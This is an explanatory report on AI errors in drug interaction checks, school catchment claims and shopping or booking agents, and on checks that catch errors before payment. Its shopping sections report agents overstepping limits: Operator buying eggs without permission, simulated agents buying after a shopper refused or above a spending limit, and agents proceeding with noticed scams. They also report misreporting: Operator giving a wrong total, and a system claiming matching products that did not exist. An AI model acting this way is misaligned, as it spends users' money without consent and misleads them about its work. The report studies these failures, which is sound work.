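A more ordinary problem is getting the active ingredient wrong. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5 read Indian outpatient prescriptions. The models had to infer each medicine's generic name, which is never printed on the prescription. Muse Spark 1.2 invented the fewest details about medicines (446) and GPT-5.6 the most (600). The published rates imply about 600 readings per model, so each model averaged between 0.7 and 1 such error per reading. The models invented an active ingredient for a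 real medicine more often than they invented a medicine.

An interaction check on an online order depends on knowing the product's ingredients. If an agent thinks a branded painkiller contains paracetamol when it contains ibuprofen, it will check the wrong drug and won't warn a customer who takes warfarin, even if its interaction database is perfect.

### From a good answer to a good decision

Tests of general health questions are a poor guide to drug interactions. The BMJ Open audit mentioned earlier found that 49.6% of chatbots' answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. But HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) lists the audit's topics as cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers ran the test in February 2025 and, according to AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate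 medical information half of the time*, worded the questions to steer the chatbots towards misinformation. The result is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't mean that half of all health answers are wrong today.

A test of newer chatbots on a less contentious subject, a wrist injury, gave better results. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the faulty answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so the differences between them could partly be due to chance.

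*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers about cancer pills. A reader could easily mistake a list that omits an interaction for a complete one.

People may also fail to get the right answer from a model that could have given it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with any source they liked. Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%,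 no better than the group who chose their own sources.

The scenarios involved recognising an illness and deciding what to do, not checking medicines, but an interaction check also depends on what the person tells the assistant. Someone ordering ibuprofen may not think to mention that they take warfarin, and an agent that sees only the shopping basket can't detect the interaction. Tests that give the model a complete medication list miss this kind of error.

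### Ordering medicine online

When someone orders medicine online, a missed interaction is usually more dangerous than a false warning, because nothing prompts the buyer to check. If someone who takes warfarin asks an agent to add ibuprofen to a grocery order and the agent doesn't warn them, they will probably take it. A false warning at least names two medicines that the buyer can ask a pharmacist about. Prescription medicines normally pass through a pharmacy, where someone may notice what the agent missed, but a supermarket may sell ibuprofen without that check.

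A false warning can still do serious harm if it leads someone to stop or delay a treatment they need. An agent might also respond to its own false warning by ordering a substitute, which could interact with something else the person takes.

False warnings may also greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 orders contain a serious interaction, and an agent performs as well as ChatGPT-5 did in the dental study. It will catch 49 of the 50 but also give a false warning on about 411 of the other 950 orders. Only about 11% of its warnings will be right, and a buyer who learns to ignore them may well miss a serious interaction.

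According to *MARD*, clinicians already routinely dismiss alerts that merely mention a "possible interaction", because the alerts don't explain how the medicines interact or what the evidence is. An explanation would give a buyer something to check, but it wouldn't prove that the warning was right. The models in Mo and colleagues' study made up convincing properties for drugs that didn't exist, and a model could presumably make up a convincing explanation for an interaction that doesn't exist.

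None of these studies tracked what people bought or took after an assistant answered them, so they can't show whether an interaction error has led anyone to buy or skip a medicine. Ceylan and colleagues also didn't record whether the interactions harmed their patients. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* comes closer to a real purchase because it tested models on the dosing instructions that Amazon's online pharmacy handles. In one example, a model received an incomplete instruction and made up an unrelated one. But the researchers wrote the example themselves to protect confidential data, so it isn't a record of an error in a customer's order.

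## Invented schools and school catchment boundaries

In November 2024, a branch of the estate agency LJ Hooker in New South Wales, Australia, advertised a rental home in Farley as close to "excellent educational institutions". *Can AI craft compelling property listings?* (Williams, 2025) reports that the listing named them as Farley Primary School and Farley High School. ChatGPT had invented both schools, and the branch had not checked the text properly.

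According to the OECD's log of AI incidents, the agency corrected the error after Guardian Australia contacted it. Williams says the branch hastily deleted the listing. The log classes the case as actual harm to consumers, but it doesn't identify anyone who wanted the house because of the schools. School names are easy to invent, since many schools are named after their suburb.

The state's rules make the estate agent responsible. NSW Government's *Misrepresentation*, its guidance for property agents, requires them to make sure everything they publish is accurate and gives no false impression. The guidance is general and doesn't mention the Farley listing. New Zealand's property regulator, REA (2024), warned agents in the same month that an AI tool's error would be no defence if they breached their professional obligations.

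Anyone can expose an invented school by searching for it. A false claim that a home is in a real school's catchment is much harder to spot, because a search will find the school and the claim may have been true a year earlier.

### How schools allocate places

In England, a state school with room for everyone who applies must normally offer them all a place. If too many children apply, the *School Admissions Code* (2021), which has the force of law, requires the school to rank them by published criteria. Children who are or have been in care usually come near the top. The school's admission authority, which may be the council, the governing body or an academy trust, sets the other criteria, so neighbouring schools can have different rules. Peterborough City Council's *How we allocate primary school places* lists siblings at the school, a home in the catchment area and a parent on the staff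 among the usual factors.

Under the Code, living in a catchment can give a child priority but doesn't guarantee a place, and families outside it can still apply. In Hampshire County Council's *Allocation of Year 3 school places for September 2026*, children who got none of their preferred schools received a place at their catchment school only "if places remained". The others went to the nearest school with space.

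Many English schools have no catchment boundary, according to *School Catchment Distances 2026*, a commercial guide from School Atlas. These schools often rank children by how far away they live, and the distance to the home of the last child offered a place becomes that year's cut-off, known as the last distance offered. Parents and estate agents often call the circle within that distance a catchment, but it describes only one year's admissions.

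School districts in the United States typically divide their territory into attendance zones and assign each address to one school for each age group. A child can normally attend the assigned school, so there is usually a real boundary to look up. But an old map can be wrong, because districts redraw their zones when schools open, close or fill up. Some districts also use lotteries or let families choose, so an address may not determine which school a child attends.

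### A cut-off that moves every year

Suppose a home is 0.58 miles from a primary school that ranks children by distance. If the last distance offered is 0.61 miles one year and 0.55 miles the next, a child living there would get a place in the first year and miss out in the second, each time by about 50 metres.

A few extra siblings can cause a change this large. Suppose the school has 60 places. In the first year, 20 go to siblings and other children with priority, which leaves 40 for children ranked by distance. In the second year 27 go to children with priority, which leaves 33. If applicants live at an even density around the school, the number inside a circle grows with the square of its radius, so:

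new cut-off = old cut-off × √(new places / old places) = 0.61 × √(33/40) ≈ 0.55 miles

Real cut-offs can move much further. The table shows three schools from Bristol City Council's *Furthest distance in kilometers that a place was offered*.

| School | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Balloon Hill | 2.830 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | 0.897 |
| Ashley Down | Not needed | 0.556 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
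| Avanti Gardens | Not needed | Not needed | 2.073 | 1.059 | 0.776 |

"Not needed" means the school did not need to use distance as a tie-break. A home 0.58 miles (0.93 km) from Avanti Gardens was inside the cut-off in 2025 and outside it in 2026. Air Balloon Hill did not need the tie-break for three years, and then a child living a kilometre away would have missed out on a place.

An assistant can also mistake the units, because Bristol publishes distances in kilometres while Haringey Council's *Distance from school of last child offered place on 1 September* uses miles. If it read Avanti Gardens' 0.776 km as miles, it would wrongly tell the family 0.58 miles away that they were inside the 2026 cut-off.

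Haringey's figures also show that a small change can be decisive. The last distance for Alexandra Park fell from 0.5550 miles in 2023 to 0.5483 in 2024, a difference of about 11 metres, which is enough to exclude a home exactly 0.55 miles away. A school can have two correct figures for the same year. These figures are for 1 September, and they can be higher than those for offer day in the spring because some families turn down their places and the council offers them to children further away.

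Surrey County Council publishes past cut-off distances "as a guide only". The next cut-off depends on how many families apply, where they live and how many places there are, and nobody knows all of this when a family is choosing a house. An assistant can work out whether a home would have been close enough in previous years, but it can't promise a place.

### What a correct answer requires

To check whether a home is in a school's catchment or attendance zone, an assistant needs the home's exact location and the current boundary, preferably as a list of coordinates. A program can then draw a straight line outwards from the home and count how often it crosses the boundary. The home is inside if the number of crossings is odd and outside if it is even.

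For a school that ranks by distance, the assistant needs the admission rules, the recent cut-offs and the official way of measuring. The Code requires schools to explain how they measure and from which points. Its sample rules use a straight line from the main entrance of the home to the main entrance of the school, with location data from Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency. If the school's entrance is 700 metres east and 620 metres north of the home's, the calculation is:

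distance = √(700² + 620²) ≈ 935 metres ≈ 0.58 miles

When the margin is only 50 metres, a rough measurement can change the answer. A postcode usually covers several homes, so measuring from its centre may be too imprecise. A walking route is normally longer than a straight line, and if the route here were 0.7 miles, the home would seem to be outside the cut-off in both years of the example. Some schools measure to a "nodal point", a fixed place other than the school. A distance is of little use without its unit and method of measurement. An information request in Devon County Council's *School admissions distance data 2025 and 2026* asked for each school's last distance, its unit, and whether it was a straight line or a walking route.

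A model that works only from text needs coordinates to do this calculation. Without them, it may rely on an estate agent's description of the house as "close to" the school, a cut-off from an old web page, or the home and school being in the same suburb. Even if all three are accurate, the child could still live too far away.

### How well models locate places

In *From Symbolic to Geometric*, Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models handle geography without maps or other tools. They used points, roads and buildings in Beijing and Los Angeles, and the boundaries of US counties and states. The table shows the share of questions that two commercial models answered correctly. The ranges cover both cities and two kinds of nearest-place question.

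| Task | Information given | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest place | Coordinates | 66–71% | 72–77% |
| Find the nearest place | Names | 22–30% | 20–23% |
| Say how two areas relate, such as whether one contains the other | Coordinates | 49% | 34% |
| Say how two areas relate, such as whether one contains the other | Names | 39% | 39% |

Parents rarely type in coordinates, so the results for named places are closer to an ordinary question about schools. When Chu and colleagues asked for distances between named places, GPT-5.1 gave a usable answer less than 5% of the time. Gemini answered more than half of these questions in both cities, but its average error was from four to more than fifty times as large as with coordinates, so a parent would be better off with no answer.

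These figures probably understate what a current assistant can do. Both models date from 2025 and mostly answered without working through the problem. Chu and colleagues were also comparing them with their own model, and deliberately left out tools. None of the questions asked whether a particular home was inside a catchment.

Tools make the calculation easier. In a separate speed test, the small model Qwen3-8B took about 140 seconds on average to work out a distance in text, but 22 seconds when it could call a program that calculates distances. An agent with such a program still has to find the right boundary or cut-off.

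The closest test of that with real addresses concerns elections. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Like an attendance zone, a congressional district has a fixed boundary, and each address belongs to one district. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't say which district the address was in. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, so about 41% of all the guides had the right district.

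Claude and Alexa+ each gave the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually named no district. The chatbots also had to list all the races and candidates, so they might have named a district more often if asked about it directly.

ChatGPT repeated at least one of the wrong districts from a website. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, it cited a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated and had put the county in the wrong district. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", corrected the page after the Post's test.

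School data could mislead an assistant in the same way. School Atlas discloses that AI extracted some of its cut-offs from council documents and that some are several years old. There is no evidence that its figures have misled anyone.

No well-sourced case shows a chatbot, search summary or property portal giving a family the wrong catchment. The error is plausible, given how models performed on place names and congressional districts, but there is no basis for estimating how often, if ever, it happens.

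### Why families find out late

For a child starting primary school in September 2026, the Code's timetable required schools to publish their admission rules by 15 March 2025. Parents had to apply by 15 January 2026, and councils made their offers on 16 April. A family that bought a house in May 2025 because an assistant had said it was in the right catchment would have waited 11 months to find out whether their child had a place.

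Parents of a younger child would have to wait longer, and the rules could change in the meantime. Admission authorities set their criteria every year, and the Code is also under review. In April, the education minister said the government intended to consult on changes to it later in the year (Gould, 2026, *Schools*).

By the time the school offer arrives, the family has paid for the house and the move, or signed a lease. They can appeal or join a waiting list, but neither guarantees a place. If they paid extra to live near the school, they can't get that money refunded.

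Families may also never learn that the assistant made a mistake. They get the same refusal whether the assistant misread last year's cut-off distance or reported it correctly and the distance then fell. A family that turned down a suitable house because an assistant wrongly placed it outside the catchment is even less likely to find out, since it has no reason to check again. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

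## How a wrong reading becomes a purchase

A misread price leads to a bad purchase only if it makes the wrong offer look best, that offer fits the limits the buyer set, and nobody questions it at checkout.

### Why low prices are more dangerous than high ones

Suppose a traveller wants a cruise for no more than £3,000 per person, and three equally suitable ones cost £2,030, £2,400 and £4,500. An agent that reads everything correctly books the cheapest. The table shows the effect of a single mistake if the agent picks the cruise that looks cheapest and then pays whatever the checkout charges.

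| Mistake | Paid per person | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| £2,030 read as £203,000 | £2,400 | £370 |
| £4,500 read as £45 | £4,500 | £2,470 |
| £400 of taxes left out of the £2,400 fare | £2,400 | £370 |
| Non-refundable £2,030 fare read as refundable | £2,030 | Up to £2,030 if the traveller cancels |

Reading £2,030 as £203,000 costs the traveller only the difference between the best offer and the next one. Reading £4,500 as £45 does much more damage, but it is easy to stop because the real price appears at checkout and is over the limit. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how well shops' websites serve agents, notes that one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and sent purchases back to the merchant's checkout. An agent that pays there can read the price again before buying.

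The missing taxes are harder to catch. The £2,400 total is within the limit, so the agent would have to notice that the total differs from the £2,000 it saw earlier. The mistake about refunds doesn't affect the price.

Low readings also change the agent's choice more often than high ones. Suppose an agent wants the cheapest of ten suitable offers at broadly similar prices, and misreads one price at random. A reading a hundred times too high changes its choice only if that offer was the cheapest, a one in ten chance, while a reading a hundred times too low changes its choice if the offer was any of the other nine.

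In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find him a cheaper internet plan, in a test reprinted by the NZ Herald. Operator reported one for $13 a month, but the provider's page said "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 he was paying. Fowler thought the price looked too low and checked the page. When he asked for the full price, Operator got it right and added that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which made the plan a bad deal. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reports that Operator ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent, which used GPT-4o's ability to interpret images.

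### How often agents choose the wrong offer

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, first published in August 2025) tested whether models notice a better offer. Each model saw a screenshot of a mock shop with eight listings, identical except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, and had to pick one for a typical shopper. The table shows how often each model missed the better offer. Choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time.

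| Model | Missed 1% discount | Missed 10% discount | Missed rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models generally did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating about four times as often as Sonnet 3.7. When the researchers varied all the prices slightly at random, all three Claude models missed the cheapest listing 8.3% of the time.

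A lower error rate can still lead to a larger loss. GPT-4o missed the 1% discount in about a quarter of trials, for an average loss of 0.26% of the price. It missed the 10% discount much less often, but the average loss was 0.68%.

Some of these mistakes were misreadings, in which the model treated all the prices as the same. In other cases the model recognised the cheaper listing but chose another, sometimes because it preferred the "standard" price. The models weren't told to choose the cheapest product. When they were given a budget that only one product met, they all chose that product every time except Claude Sonnet 3.5, which failed 4% of the time.

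An agent can also overpay after reading every price correctly. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues estimated that if a shop gave a product an "Overall Pick" badge, the seller could, without losing sales, raise its price by 65% with GPT-4.1, 92% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Real requests often come with several conditions. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 150 requests on live shopping sites, with up to five rounds of added requirements, such as a minimum rating, free delivery or the lowest price. Four web agents (Agent-E, SeeAct, WebVoyager and Browser Use) completed an average of 28.5% of easy requests, 17% of medium ones and about 10% of hard ones. OpenAI's Deep Research, which is designed for long searches, completed 20% of the hard ones.

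Some failures had little to do with reading. One agent couldn't filter by price because it couldn't drag the slider. Others stuck with a product after finding that it didn't meet the requirements. OpenAI's system sometimes claimed to have found a matching product when none existed. If an agent bought the wrong product in one of these ways, the price could look normal. But the test scored only what the agents found, and the systems are more than a year old.

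### What agents do at the buying step

An agent that has chosen the wrong product can still check with the buyer before ordering it. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated shop with real listings from the Chinese marketplace Taobao. In the conversational version, a second model played a shopper who began with a vague request and gave details when asked. GPT-5, which had the best overall score, bought exactly the right product in only 33% of tasks.

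The researchers had GPT-5 classify the mistakes in Claude Sonnet 4's failed conversations. Nearly 80% of the mistakes at the buying step (not of all purchases) were purchases made without confirming important details or after the shopper had explicitly refused.

The agent's instructions may explain some of the hasty purchases. It was told to confirm the product and not to buy if the shopper refused, but also to buy the most suitable product before the conversation ended, without confirmation if necessary. A commercial agent with better instructions might make fewer such purchases.

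Some agents also act early or buy too much. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) tested eight open models in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. GPT-OSS 20B made 15.3% of its additions to the basket before the customer had confirmed them. Qwen3.5 35B was the best at finding what the customer wanted, but about 11% of the items in its final baskets were extras.

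A spending limit in the request doesn't always stop an agent from overspending. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated shop that was told to spend under $20 on a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood. It bought a children's protein shake listed at $100. The limit appeared only in the model's instructions, and nothing in the shop enforced it.

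An agent may also notice a problem and go ahead anyway. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested six models on copies of shopping and booking sites, some altered to defraud visitors. The agents completed nearly all tasks on the honest sites, but went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment. In 45% of all successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One questioned a rental deposit payable to a private owner, then proceeded with the booking. An agent could presumably also say that a cruise looks suspiciously cheap and still book it.

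### Stalled bookings and wrong payments

On airline websites, agents often fail before they can pay. In a 2026 trial, the consultancy Bain tried to book flights with several large airlines and two online travel agencies, using browser agents, travel agencies' plug-ins and AI-generated booking links. None of the three methods could reliably reach the payment page. Some browser agents got stuck on date pickers and fare menus, sometimes for 10 to 20 minutes, before giving up and sending the user to another site. Security checks and expired sessions stopped others.

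This wasted time but didn't cost anyone a fare. Bain counted a booking as successful once the tool reached the payment page, so the trial couldn't measure how often an agent would have paid for the wrong flight. Bain also didn't name the models.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) let agents make real payments of only a few cents. Their results, published in November, cover 12 models on 80 tasks that required buying financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The payment system was built for software, so the agents had no date pickers or security checks to get through. Only 8 of the 175 failed runs ended because the agent didn't finish. In 110 of them, the main fault was paying twice for the same thing or paying more than the listed price.

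The best current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, failed just one task each, and none of them made a payment or budget error. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, passed only 2 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. Models from the same family also differed widely. When a seller asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

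Each model attempted each task only once, and the researchers' company, BlockRun, runs the service the agents used to access the models. Still, the results suggest that as more shops let agents order without using a website, fewer agents may get stuck, but more of the remaining failures could involve money.

### Wrong purchases outside the laboratory

The best-documented wrong purchase also comes from Fowler's test of Operator. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged in to his grocery accounts, which had his credit cards saved, so that it could search. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It moved on to Instacart, where a dozen cost $13.19, and bought them while Fowler was away from his computer.

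The total came to $31, including delivery, service and priority fees, a bag charge and a tip. Operator gave Fowler a total of $19.68. He thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably hid some of the fees from Operator.

Operator had permission to search but not to buy, and it was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, classifies the outcome as unintentional. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent is also meant to ask before buying anything.

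The 72 eggs delivered to Matt Smith, described earlier, were another unwanted purchase, although Smith completed the checkout himself. Neither order began with a misread price. Operator reported the wrong total, but only after it had paid.

People can also talk agents into losing money. Better price reading wouldn't have prevented the case reported in PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), in which Wall Street Journal staff persuaded an AI agent running a small shop to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

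### How small errors add up over a booking

Even a small error rate matters if an agent has to read many values. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde checked what their eight models said about prices, stock and basket totals against the shop's records. Between 1.1% (Gemma 4 31B) and 4.5% (Gemma 4 26B) of these statements were wrong. Not all the errors were misreadings, but the figures give a rough idea of how often a small model gets a number wrong.

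Suppose an agent compares four cruises and reads the fare, taxes, sailing date, cabin type and cancellation terms of each. That makes 20 values. If the chance of an error is p for each of n values, and the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Values read | p = 0.1% | p = 1.1% | p = 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 21% |
| 20 | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| 40 | 4% | 36% | 84% |

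If a booking involves 20 values and the agent gets 1.1% of them wrong, about one booking in five would contain an error. Far fewer would cost the traveller money, because many errors concern cruises the agent would have rejected anyway. Suppose one error in ten leads to a worse booking, and a check at checkout catches half of those. The chance of a costly error is then 0.011 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.055% per value, which comes to about 1% of bookings. Both fractions are invented for the example, and the result depends heavily on them.

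The independence assumption is also doubtful. A fault in reading one site's number format would affect every fare on that site. As with false drug warnings, the errors would then be concentrated in fewer cases. They might also do less harm, because an agent that reads all four fares as a hundred times too low will still choose the cheapest cruise. But one error can cause others. An agent that gets the sailing date wrong may then look up the fare, taxes and cabins for the wrong week.

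*DeepShop* provides some evidence that errors cluster in the same requests. Browser Use got the product details right in 36.0% of the requests that specified them, the filters in 34.3% and the sort order in 30.7%. If these were independent and every request included all three, it would have satisfied only about 4% of requests in full, but it satisfied 32%. Some requests didn't include all three, but that explains only part of the gap, so the agent must often have got everything right or several things wrong at once.

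### Why test scores don't give the real error rate

An agent that fails 70% of a benchmark's tasks may get a smaller share of its users' orders wrong, because researchers choose difficult tasks to show which model is better. *EComAgentBench* (2026), which hides parts of what the shopper wants in different places, is hard by design, according to the paper. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, tasks built around dishonest sellers made up about a third of the total but 61% of the failures. Reordering the same shampoo from the same shop every month is a much easier task.

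Many failures are also harmless. In *EComAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 chose a different product from the intended one in 17 cases that the automated judge accepted. The researchers rechecked them all and found that every product was a valid alternative, but a stricter test would have counted them as errors. In one *Agent Money Benchmark* task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed because it paid a seller a second time for the same data, which cost a tenth of a cent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to pay again and passed, although it spent more by buying the data elsewhere for a full cent.

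Some failed tasks end without a purchase, so a model can succeed more often and also make more wrong purchases. In *ShopSimulator*, extra training raised the small model Qwen3-8B's success rate on single-message requests from 14% to 39%. It also raised the share of tasks in which the model completed a purchase from 61% to 97%. As a result, the share of tasks that ended in a wrong purchase rose from 47% to 58%.

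Tests can also make agents look better than they would be in practice. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde point out that prices and stock never changed in their shop, which also had no delivery rules or awkward web pages. Their simulated customer sometimes helped a struggling agent by giving it the exact product name, which a real customer might not know.

There is no known public count of how many purchases agents complete or how many of those go wrong, so the rate of costly mistakes in real use can't be calculated from public data. Shops and payment companies may have their own figures. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer guide published in November 2026, warns that banks may hold customers responsible for an agent's mistaken order, but its example is hypothetical and it doesn't estimate how common such orders are.

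News reports can't show how common these errors are without the total number of purchases, since two unwanted egg orders would be worrying among 1,000 purchases but trivial among 10 million. People are also much more likely to report receiving 72 unexpected eggs than overpaying by £370 for a cruise, because they may never find out about the cheaper offer. Even a company with complete records of its sales and complaints would miss most errors of that kind, unless it also recorded the offers the agent rejected and the prices the agent attributed to them.

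## Checks that catch errors before payment

An agent can check its work at each stage between loading a page and paying. The earliest checks are ordinary code and take very little computation. Later checks need more answers from a model, an outside database or the buyer's attention.

### Checking the page and quoting it

The agent should first check that it received the page it requested. In the conference talk *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* (AI Engineer, 2026), Giedrius Šteimantas of the data company Oxylabs explains that a server can report success and still send a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. He gives the example of an agent that opens ten shop pages, gets three usable ones and passes all ten to the model. Šteimantas is mainly concerned with the cost of processing useless pages, and his company sells a service that filters them out. But a model that receives a page without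 a price may make one up.

A simple program can reject any page that doesn't contain both the product's name and something that looks like a price. It won't catch a price that is out of date or belongs to another product.

Next, the agent can save the exact words behind every value it extracts. For a German cruise page, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "value": 2030.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
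  "basis": "per person",
  "quote": "2.030,00 € pro Person"
}
```

A program then searches the page for the quotation and converts the number again. If the agent had recorded 203000, the second conversion would expose the error, as long as the program doesn't reuse the code that caused it. The program should also search the page as the site sent it, because if the number has lost its comma in a converted copy, the check would confirm the wrong number.

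Requiring an agent to quote its source works best against fabrication. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used an agent to work out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. If it had been required to quote a source for that price, it would have had no text to quote, and a program could have stopped it there.

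A quotation doesn't prove that the price belongs to the right product or sailing date. Saving the nearest heading along with the price helps, but the agent can still pick the wrong heading. If the page itself is wrong, the quotation will still match it.

Booking terms are harder to check this way. A page might list a deposit as refundable until 60 days before departure, and the agent might report only that it is refundable. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabrications, describes models that classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Such a model could flag the missing condition, though it can also make mistakes.

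### Comparing a price with similar offers

Once the agent has a number, it can run a range check. If five comparable cruises cost £2,100, £2,600, £2,900, £3,400 and £3,900 per person, the median is £2,900. A reading of £203,000 is 70 times the median and exceeds any sensible limit.

A reasonable rule would flag any fare above five times the median (£14,500) or below a fifth of it (£580). If the true fare is between £2,100 and £3,900, it catches every fare that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, in either direction.

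It is better to compare prices with the median than with the mean because one misread price hardly changes the median. With the misread £203,000 included, the median of the six prices is £3,150, but the mean is about £36,300. All five correct fares are below a fifth of that mean, so a program that used the mean would flag every cruise on the list.

Smaller errors pass the check. If a cruise costs £2,030 per person and the agent reads that as the total for two, the number still looks normal for a cruise. If the agent then halves it to £1,015 per person, the result is about a third of the median and still passes. Tighter limits of half and double the median would catch £1,015, but they would also flag a genuine off-season fare of £1,400.

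The check also fails when all the prices are wrong in the same way. If five fares are each a hundred times too high, none stands out, so some of the comparison prices should come from another site or an earlier search.

Real prices can be extreme too. A last-minute cabin at £500 and a luxury suite at £16,000 would both fail even the wider limits. An agent that discards every flagged offer would hide the bargain and lose the good cruise whose price was misread as £203,000. The agent should read the page again and, if the second reading confirms a low price, show the offer to the buyer with a warning. If the budget is £3,000, the agent can reject a confirmed £16,000 suite without a warning.

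For some goods, the price range is too wide to help catch errors. A watch can sell for £120 or £12,000, so the agent has to compare prices for the same model.

For repeat purchases, the buyer's past orders are a better guide than the market. Winstand, in *I read the 107-comment OpenClaw garlic thread*, retells a Reddit user's account of an agent that bought groceries without trouble for three months, then ordered 40 heads of garlic because two heads had become two kilograms. Winstand suggests that the buyer review any purchase where the unit changes, the quantity is more than three times the usual or the price is more than double the usual, as well as every purchase of medicine. The unit rule matters most here because the number stayed at 2 when the unit changed. The story is second-hand and comes from a blog that promotes a computing service for agents, but the suggested rules are easy to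 add.

### Asking the model several times

A range check is little use for catching a wrong cancellation deadline or opening time. But a model that invents a fact often invents a different one when asked again, so an agent can repeat the question and measure how much the answers differ.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method on which much later work builds. They collect ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the measure is:

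semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers give a deposit of £250, however they word it, the entropy is 0. If four give £200, three give £250 and three give 10% of the fare, it is about 1.09. Ten different answers would produce the maximum, 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and maths, mostly with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It averaged 0.790, and a version that ignored meaning averaged 0.691.

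The grouping can cause false alarms. In one example, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, and so treated the model as uncertain. It might also separate "£250" from "£250 per person", although an agent should check that difference.

Repeating questions also takes a lot of computation. Checking 20 values ten times each requires 200 answers, so an agent might reserve the method for facts that decide the purchase. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computation, semantic entropy probes, which estimate the model's uncertainty from its internal signals. A developer who can only access a commercial model over the internet usually can't see those signals.

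Other successors change how the method measures disagreement. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) mentions SINdex, which groups answers by a numerical measure of similarity. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Its best run scored 0.825 on its own benchmark, where semantic entropy alone scored 0.595. Semantic entropy had scored 0.790 in its original tests, so its accuracy depends heavily on the questions and models.

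### Why repeated answers can agree and be wrong

A model may repeat the same wrong amount ten times out of ten if it has learned last year's deposit, if the page it reads is wrong, or if the software that prepared the page dropped a comma. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't help with systematic errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods separately on errors that varied between answers and errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra answers. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but no fewer repeated ones.

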